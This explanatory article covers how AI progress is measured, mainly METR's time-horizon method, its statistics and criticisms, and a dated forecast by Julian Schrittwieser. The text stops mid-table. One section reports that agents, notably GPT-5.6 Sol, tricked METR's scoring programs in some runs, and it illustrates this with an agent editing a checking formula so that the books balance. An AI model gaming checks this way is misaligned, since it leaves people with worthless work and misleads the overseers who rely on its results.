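# How AI progress is measured from day-long tasks to expert work and scientific discovery

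## The forecast and what would confirm it

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving models work and comparing the results with what people achieve. For decades that work was mostly short items such as exam questions, pictures to label or board game positions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now get nearly full marks on many such tests, so researchers have turned to measures that resemble a job more closely. They time how long a task takes a skilled person and see whether a model can finish it, ask professionals to choose between a model's work and a colleague's, and check whether a model can discover something nobody knew. Forecasters use the same measures to predict when further advances will happen.

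Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published one such forecast on 27 September 2025, in a blog post titled *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He had earlier worked on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. His post made three dated claims:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for full days, meaning eight working hours.
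- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match the performance of human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

He based them on two charts. One, from the research nonprofit METR, plots the length of the tasks that successive models can complete. The other, from OpenAI, shows results on GDPval, a test in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

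Schrittwieser argues that people judge AI by the mistakes they see today, much as many people in early 2020 judged Covid-19 by the few cases around them, and overlook how quickly repeated doubling adds up. He therefore extended the existing trends to get his dates. The usual objection is that AI progress could slow as an epidemic does. Case counts stop doubling when a virus runs short of people to infect, and the early part of the curve gives little warning of when that will happen. Because his claims have dates, they can at least be proved wrong.

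In October 2025 Schrittwieser discussed the forecast on the MAD Podcast, where he also talked about scientific discovery. His predicted date for a breakthrough is known here only second-hand, from Learning Library's *AI’s Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*. This is the transcript of a video about the podcast and the post, in which the commentator tells viewers to expect "maybe a Nobel Prize scientific breakthrough in 2027, 2028 somewhere in there". He mixes his own opinions with Schrittwieser's throughout and is loose with numbers. He says models went from 15-minute tasks to two-hour tasks in seven months, which is three doublings, but shortly afterwards gives the doubling time as seven months. The range 2027 to 2028 is therefore best read as roughly what Schrittwieser expected, not as his exact wording.

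### Basic concepts

Suppose a small firm asks an accountant to reconcile a year of its ledger with its bank statements and write the owner a two-page memo on why cash ran short in the autumn. The job takes the accountant eight hours. The firm then gives the same job to an agent, a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The agent opens the files, runs a calculation and uses the result to decide what to do next, whereas a chatbot without tools could only advise the owner on how to do the job. After forty minutes, the agent delivers a reconciled ledger and a memo.

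The job's human time is eight hours, and this agent's running time is forty minutes. METR's chart measures task length in human time, so an agent that took sixty hours over the same ledger would get the same credit. News about AI often reports running time instead. The commentator in Learning Library mentions Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 built a copy of the office chat program Slack in 30 hours, and a story that OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on a task for 60 hours. These running times are evidence that an agent can keep going, but a slow agent can also keep going for 60 hours on something that a person would finish in a few hours. The commentator acknowledges this about the Codex story when he points out that METR measures the human equivalent.

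Delivering one ledger correctly is weak evidence that the agent will get the next one right. If twenty firms give it similar books and it gets ten right, its success rate on jobs of this kind is 50%. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The choice of rate changes the forecast dates considerably. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, the speaker notes that the 80% curve has the same slope as the 50% curve but sits lower. Extending METR's trend, he gets a full day of intellectual work in early 2027 at 50%, and perhaps in 2028 at a higher success rate.

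A rough calculation helps explain the gap. Suppose the accountant's job consists of eight one-hour steps that must all come out right, and the agent never notices or repairs a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability \(p\), the whole job succeeds with probability \(p^8\). An agent that gets 90% of the steps right then finishes only about 43% of the jobs. To finish 50% of the jobs, it needs to get about 92% of the steps right; for 80% it needs about 97%, and for 99% about 99.9%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents do correct mistakes and steps are seldom independent. But they show why a small gain in reliability per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes, and why an owner who wants the books right nearly every time may wait much longer than the 50% figure suggests.

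The two halves of the job also differ in how easily they can be checked. Reconciling the ledger is verifiable, because a program can check in a second whether the balances agree. Writing the memo is judgment-heavy, because only someone who knows the trade can assess whether it identifies the real cause of the shortage, and even an expert may not be sure until the following autumn. Most professional work includes both kinds of task. A test that scores only the ledger will pass an agent that reconciles it correctly, even if the agent blames the wrong supplier in its memo.

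### Why one step does not imply the next

Schrittwieser's sequence runs from a day of autonomous work to parity with experts and then to discovery, but these stages may not form a single scale. The commentator in Learning Library partly treats them as one, attributing to Schrittwieser the argument that the hours an AI can work track economically useful work so closely that the two amount to the same metric. The two may well have risen together in models so far, but they are defined differently, so the relationship could stop holding for the next model.

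A task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Copying a thousand receipts into a spreadsheet takes a person all day and needs little skill, while an experienced auditor may spot a forged invoice in ten minutes. An agent could therefore have a time horizon of eight hours on tasks that a program can score but still write memos that a senior accountant would send back. It could also write better short memos than most accountants but lose track of a ledger halfway through the year.

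An agent's work can be compared with a professional's only if a professional has done the same work, and for a discovery nobody has. If the agent, while reconciling the books, noticed a statistical sign of fraud that no accountant had known about, a grader would have no colleague's version to compare it with. Other accountants would have to test the sign on other firms' books and check whether someone had already described it under another name. Because others accept a finding as new only after such checks, a blind comparison on the day cannot establish its novelty.

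AI may also make discoveries without first passing through the earlier steps. According to the commentator, Schrittwieser's own example is move 37, which AlphaGo played against a Go master in 2016. Go commentators took it for a mistake, and strong players saw how good it was only as the game went on. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it would have scored zero on any test of day-long tasks or professional work, yet it found something that experts had missed. It could do this because a game of Go produces a clear winner within hours, and the program could practise on millions of games. Whether the example carries over to science depends largely on how far scientific questions can be scored as quickly and clearly. Some mathematics can be, since a program can check a proof written in a suitable language, but testing a claim about the cause of a disease takes years of trials.

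Scientists do not always need to know how a machine reached its answer. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, points out that crystallographers may find conditions under which a protein crystallizes without fully understanding why they work, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. For him, trust begins with testing and with knowing which data the developers used for training and which they held out. Knowing the training data matters for any claim that a language model has made a discovery. If the answer was already in the training text, the model may have retrieved it, and the result is useful but not new.

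### What would settle each claim

The claim about full days could refer to how long a model runs or to how long its task would take a person. On running time, it would have come true almost at once, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reported 30-hour run, two days after the post. Schrittwieser was extending METR's chart, which uses human time, so that is the fair reading. A model released by the end of June 2026 with a time horizon of at least eight hours would confirm the claim. If the best model by then fell clearly short of eight hours even at a 50% success rate, the claim would be wrong. Schrittwieser named no success rate, and a model could reach eight hours at 50% but only two at 80%. The forecast would then hold on the chart he used, but an employer who reads "work for full days" in the ordinary sense would have reason to feel misled.

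Schrittwieser's forecast was also bolder than a simple extension of the seven-month trend. Starting from two hours, the figure in Learning Library, a model needs two more doublings to reach eight hours. At seven months each, counted from the date of the post, those doublings would end in late November 2026. Reaching eight hours by the end of June requires a doubling time of about four and a half months, or slightly more if the count begins when the two-hour model came out. The early-2027 date in the CBMM talk comes from the same METR trend. If models reach eight hours a few months after June, that would be evidence against Schrittwieser's date but not much evidence against the trend.

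"Autonomously" is also open to interpretation. Suppose the agent stops to ask the owner about a missing receipt. A human accountant would do the same, and we would still say the accountant had done the books. But if the owner has to correct the agent every half hour, the work is no longer autonomous in any useful sense. A workable reading is that a person sets the task, supplies the materials, and then does not steer the agent until it hands in the result. The commentator's paraphrase, "without human intervention", is stricter and would rule out the question about the receipt.

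Whether AI matches experts is better judged by whether it wins at least as often as it loses in blind comparisons with their work. OpenAI's test yields a win-or-tie rate, the share of these comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's. A rate of 50% is too low to count as a match because it includes ties. Suppose graders compare 100 of the agent's memos with 100 by accountants and call 20 of the pairs a tie. A second accountant of equal skill would win about 40 and lose about 40, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. An agent at 50% with the same number of ties would have won 30 and lost 50.

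Because the forecast is about "many industries", it has to be checked industry by industry. A model that won 80% of comparisons in five industries and 20% in five others would average 50% while matching experts in only half of them. The forecast would be confirmed if, by the end of 2026, a single model matched experts in most of a broad range of industries, on tasks that working professionals recognise as theirs. It would fail if experts' work still won more often in most industries. The phrase "at least one model" leaves open whether the public must have access to the model, and a company's claims about an unreleased model are hard for anyone else to check.

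Impressions from users, even eminent ones, cannot replace such a comparison. *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) quotes Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist and 2013 Nobel laureate in chemistry, who says AI has progressed from junior research assistant to PhD student to postdoc, and that Anthropic's Claude Code is now "equivalent to a colleague". His view is evidence of how useful he finds it, but he had no human colleague doing the same work for a blind comparison.

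The claim for the end of 2027 is worded more weakly than the other two, although it sounds like the strongest. In the example with 100 memos, the agent that lost 50 comparisons also won 30. Some readers would accept 30 wins in 100 as "frequently", so a model could frequently outperform experts before it matched them overall. The commentator's version, that AI will be "routinely exceeding human experts", is more demanding and probably closer to what most people take the forecast to mean. A fair test would require clearly more wins than losses on many kinds of task, including those that rely heavily on judgment. The claim would be wrong on any ordinary reading if professionals still won most comparisons on most kinds of task at the end of 2027.

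A Nobel-level discovery is hardest to judge, because it requires deciding both whether the finding is good enough and how much of it the AI did. Scientific American gives three criteria for quality from Bengt Nordén, a chemist and former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry: the discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further scientific understanding. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which dates from 2016, sets a strict standard for the AI's share. According to Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025), a discovery counts only if the AI oversees the whole project, from forming the hypothesis to designing the experiment and analysing the data. This requires far more autonomy than the full-day claim does, since the accountant's agent received its question from the owner. A looser standard would count a finding if the AI supplied the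 decisive idea, even if scientists chose the problem and ran the experiments.

The forecast would be supported if, by the end of 2028, independent scientists had reproduced a result that specialists judged comparable to prize-winning work, and a full record showed what the AI and people each contributed. The prize itself is a bad test because committees often wait decades to recognize a result and can currently honour only people and organizations. Evidence against the forecast would take longer to gather because Nordén's last criterion concerns what a finding leads to. A result from 2027 might look minor in 2028 and important ten years later. If no plausible candidate had appeared by the end of 2028, that would count heavily against the forecast but could not quite refute it.

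## How a time horizon is calculated

Schrittwieser's claim about full days rests on METR's chart, where each point is one model's time horizon. METR estimates a time horizon from roughly a thousand task attempts per model, and the result depends on the tasks it chose, the people it timed and the shape of the curve it fitted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, called TH1. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, called TH1.1, and kept the method.

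### The tasks

Most of the tasks come from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench adds a few machine-learning research problems, each meant to take eight hours. Early models such as GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person longer than a minute, so Kwa and colleagues also wrote 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds.

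One SWAA item, identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute HCAST task is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another. The solver has to infer the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without changing what the tool does.

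METR counts only work that forms a single, connected task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems between them. A day spent copying receipts into a spreadsheet is long but easy, and it wouldn't count as a day-long task for the same reason.

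A program scores every task, which lets METR run many attempts but rules out tasks like the accountant's memo. The tasks are also less messy than real work in other ways. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as scarce resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while they estimated that writing a good research paper has between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowered models' success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so the growth trend may carry over to messier work even if the horizons themselves do not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes that the trend carries over, arguing that horizons on companies'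 own work are far shorter and have grown more slowly.

### The people behind the human times

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the HCAST tasks and timed them. These contractors had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA items. People had eight hours to get as far as they could on RE-Bench tasks, so METR set the length of those tasks at eight hours. A model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

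When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one contractor needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In a later note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the estimated task lengths by about 25%.

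The contractors started each task without background knowledge of the project, which slowed them down. Kwa and colleagues tested this by giving real issues from one of METR's code repositories to both contractors and the people who maintain the code. A maintainer fixed one issue in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes before it could be used. Across the four issues with times for both groups, contractors were between five and 18 times slower. Much of the difference arose because contractors had to find out things the maintainers already knew, such as which tools the project uses and where similar bugs had turned up before.

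If the same ratio held for METR's suite, a task rated at eight hours would take someone who knew the code about 27 to 90 minutes. The gap is probably smaller, since METR designs its tasks to need little background. METR still advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, so employers are mistaken to compare a model's horizon with an experienced employee's working day.

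In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human sample is far too small and consists of its authors' peers. METR concedes part of this. In his note, Kwa acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors, and that different conventions for human times could shift horizons by more than a quarter. He responds that METR applied the same conventions throughout, which makes comparisons between models more reliable than any single horizon.

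### From attempts to a curve

METR now runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Each run then counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that completes most of an eight-hour task usually gets no credit.

Next METR fits a curve that relates success to human time:

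\[
p(t)=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}
\]

Here \(t\) is the human time of a task and \(p(t)\) is the predicted probability that the agent completes it. The logistic function \(\sigma\) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter \(h\) is the 50% time horizon, because when \(t=h\) the bracket equals zero and \(\sigma(0)\) is one half. The slope \(\beta\) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of time matter, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to 16.

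For each agent, METR chooses the \(h\) and \(\beta\) that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of \(n\) a weight of \(1/\sqrt{n}\). A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones, which stops a large family from dominating the result. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate \(q\):

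\[
t_q=h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}
\]

If an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, then \(2=8\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}\), so \(\beta=1\) and the curve simplifies to \(p(t)=8/(8+t)\), with \(t\) in hours.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
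| 32 hours | 20% |

An employer who gives this agent one day-long job every morning gets a correct result on half the days. If the employer splits the day into eight one-hour jobs, the agent gets all eight right on only about 39% of days, because the chances of success multiply as they did over the accountant's eight steps. According to METR's January note, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, which would limit this agent to ten-minute tasks.

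Even the ten-minute figure relies on the curve in a range where there is little data to check it. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

A predicted success rate of 50% is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. When METR ran GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success. An employer could rely on the agent for the jobs it always gets right, but can't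 use the horizon to identify them.

The logistic curve also doesn't explain why agents fail. One simple explanation is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If that risk halved its chance of success every eight hours, it would complete about 6% of 32-hour tasks, not the 20% in the table. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the logistic curve with a constant-risk curve on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It finds that the two rank the models almost identically and give similar horizons, and it treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary rather than a description of how agents fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that horizon curves alone cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task. We therefore cannot conclude from a horizon that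 an agent halfway through a long task is less likely to fail in the second half.

### Confidence intervals and doubling times

METR estimates how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It then fits the curve to the resulting data set and records the horizon. METR repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

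These intervals are wide. METR estimated four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from five to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. Because the interval starts at five hours, the 12-hour estimate does not by itself establish that the model has passed the eight hours in Schrittwieser's forecast.

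The doubling time comes from a second calculation. METR takes the logarithm of each leading model's horizon and fits a straight line to it by release date:

\[
\log h_i=a+b\,d_i,\qquad \text{doubling time}=\frac{\log 2}{b}
\]

In this formula, \(h_i\) is the horizon of model \(i\), \(d_i\) is its release date, \(a\) is the line's starting level and \(b\) is its slope. In the original data, the doubling time was 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249 days, proportionally much narrower than the interval for any one model's horizon. If a suite contains easy tasks, all the models' horizons look longer, which raises the whole line but leaves its slope nearly unchanged.

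Kwa and colleagues show that errors in the doubling time affect long-range forecasts much more than errors in the horizons themselves. If horizons start at the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1 and double every 218 days, they would reach a working month of 167 hours after about 4.8 years. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, that date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later. For a forecast only nine months ahead, such as Schrittwieser's, a delay of 0.6 years would be most of the forecast period.

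It is also unclear whether a straight line is the right fit. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR responds to such doubts by saying that an exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but the comparison excludes most of the models that a forecast for 2027 would start from.

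### Few long tasks and uncertain times

The suite has to cover tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, so it has few at the long end, where the best models' horizons now fall. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about the AI race from just 14 samples. It also shows that sparse data can skew the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Its failures on every task between two and four hours long pulled the whole curve down.

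METR largely accepts the criticism. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. When he left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, fell from just under 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes, below the eight-hour threshold. Almost all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

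METR now warns on its website that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from an extended set of tasks. The additions include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

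Another weakness is that some task times are estimated rather than measured. In TH1, 21 tasks had no successful timed attempt, so a researcher judged how long they should take. In TH1.1, 29% of tasks have estimated times, including most of the longer ones. Barry compared estimated and measured times for the same tasks and found that 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the measured time. An estimate of eight hours could therefore be for a task that takes two hours or 32.

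Errors this large tend to inflate time horizons, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those whose times someone overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. As a rough check, Barry lowered every rating above eight hours to eight, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. A second method adds more noise to the task times and extrapolates back to estimate the result with no noise. It suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, though he could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

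There is also a bias in the other direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times because contractors often gave up for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, and someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting these failures would increase the time estimates and raise the horizons.

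Kwa answers that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so errors of a factor of two or three barely affect the long-run slope. He also concedes a point from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that if METR has systematically misjudged the long tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. Such an error would matter for Schrittwieser's mid-2026 date, which needed a faster pace than the long-run trend.

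### Does difficulty rise evenly with time?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. This assumption doesn't hold for the easiest tasks, because models occasionally fail ones that should be trivial. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

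Barry tried other curves for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The results mostly stayed within METR's published intervals. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates, but he says METR keeps the simple one because readers can understand it, the suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters, and the full analysis already requires about 300,000 fits.

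In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Their method adds flexibility without fitting a separate flexible curve to each model. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the successes and failures of all the models, then used a single curve, shared by every model, to describe how that difficulty changes with the time the task takes humans. To test the method, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families and predicted those results from the rest. Their predictions had a lower average error than the METR-style baseline on all twelve measures.

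The shared curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The flat stretch may be partly due to time people spent on things that lengthen a task without making it harder. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of contractors and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

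The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The new and old curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that their estimates of each model's general ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

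This result supports Schrittwieser's extrapolation from two hours to eight fairly well, because difficulty rises steadily with task length over that range. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty beyond that point keeps rising at the same rate, flattens again or rises faster. Any forecast of horizons of weeks or months therefore depends on an assumption about how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours.

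### Measuring models against people's own success rates

A 50% success rate on day-long tasks is less poor than it sounds, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied the horizon calculation to their contractors, the contractors' 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, even though METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes to use people's success curve as the yardstick in place of a fixed percentage. A model's human-relative horizon is then the task length at which its curve crosses the human one. With \(m\) for the model and \(p\) for people, setting the two logistic curves equal gives a crossing point \(t^*\):

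\[
\log t^*=\frac{\beta_m\log h_m-\beta_p\log h_p}{\beta_m-\beta_p}
\]

The agent in the table has \(h_m=8\) hours and \(\beta_m=1\). If people have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a gentler slope of 0.5, the two curves cross at four hours, where both succeed 67% of the time. The agent does better than people on one-hour tasks (89% versus 80%) and worse on 16-hour tasks (33% versus 50%). If a later agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same slope as the first agent, the curves cross at 16 hours, so one doubling on METR's chart quadruples the task length at which the agent matches people.

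Using METR's human data, the post finds that the human-relative horizon has risen much more steeply than the 50% horizon and is better described by faster-than-exponential growth. If that is right, METR's chart understates how quickly models are catching up with people. The human-relative horizon also fits Schrittwieser's second claim better than a horizon set at a fixed success rate, because a model matches experts when it fails no more often than they do.

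Its drawback is that it depends heavily on the human curve. If people in the example had a 50% horizon of 32 hours instead of 16, the agent's human-relative horizon would fall from four hours to two. As the two slopes approach each other, the crossing point can move towards infinity or zero, and small errors in either slope change the result greatly.

METR's human data cannot support a fair comparison between people and models on long tasks. Its pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly, or for giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure of an hour and a half artificially low for that reason. A model that outperforms these contractors on long tasks is being compared with people who often had good reason to stop trying. A fair comparison would need people whose pay depended on finishing day-long tasks, and enough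 of them to measure how often they still failed.

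## Time-horizon results from minutes to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% time horizon of three and a half minutes. In November 2026, press reports put the horizon of the company's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The table shows the main steps in between. Dates are release months, except those for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are the months of METR's estimates.

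| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | TH1.1 |
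| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | lower bound only | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 h to over 270 h | range depends on how cheating is scored | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 h | none in press reports | TH2 |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged suite. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a term in the fit that discourages extreme parameter values. METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12.

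Figures from before and after the correction are therefore not directly comparable. With the full 20% cut, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be four hours and 16 minutes, so the table slightly understates the increase from that model to the next.

The size of that step is uncertain. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. He leaves open whether the jump was real or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

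The software that runs the agents also affects the scores. METR switched from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. On the same TH1 tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 minutes to 78. METR attributes only a small share of the differences between its old and new estimates to the software, but it could account for a half-hour gap between two models.

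METR doesn't measure every release and cautions readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026 the newest entry was still Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 had a published horizon.

### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have tricked the scoring program, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours with the cheating runs scored as failures and more than 270 hours with them scored as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

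The fitted curve explains how the gap can become so large. Suppose the curve has a slope of 0.6, which is roughly what the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply. An agent that passes 41% of 20-hour tasks then has a 50% horizon of 11 hours, and one that passes 83% of them has a horizon of about 270 hours. Rescoring about two in five of the 20-hour runs from fail to pass therefore multiplies the horizon by about 25. The longest tasks in the suite take 30 hours, so the higher figure comes from extending the curve to tasks nine times as long as any the model attempted.

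Counting a cheating run as a failure may underrate an agent that could have done the task but took an available shortcut, while counting it as a success gives credit for work that nobody did. The stricter scoring is right for the firm with the ledger, since books that balance only because the agent edited the checking formula are worthless. But 11 hours may be too low an estimate for someone forecasting what the same model could do with better training.

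The two estimates differ by 4.6 doublings, or nearly 17 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Any trend line that includes this model depends heavily on which estimate the forecaster uses.

### What the November update changed

Most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a February progress report and called for much longer tasks. TH1.1 had raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but that was still too few to measure models that could solve most of them. Kinniment and colleagues presented results from a longer suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026.

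METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks would take people instead of timing them, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The practical reason is that timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of skilled labour, and some of them may fail. METR had also timed people on only five of TH1.1's 31 long tasks. If an estimate is off by a factor of four, as some earlier ones were, a task rated at 40 hours really takes 10 or 160 hours.

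Faisal also relays The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "About a working week" could mean 35 hours or 50. If it means 40, the best horizon rose from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every four months.

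That is close to the reported trend, but improvements in the models may not explain the whole rise. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, GPT-5's measured horizon grew by 55% although the model had not changed. The move to TH2 could have raised or lowered measured horizons by a similar amount. The trend also covers only verifiable tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the judgment-heavy tasks METR added in the same update.

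### Why the doubling times differ

Doubling times calculated from METR's data range from less than three months to seven months, depending mainly on the first year of data included and the task suite used.

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | TH1 | 212 days (7 months) | 3.3 times |
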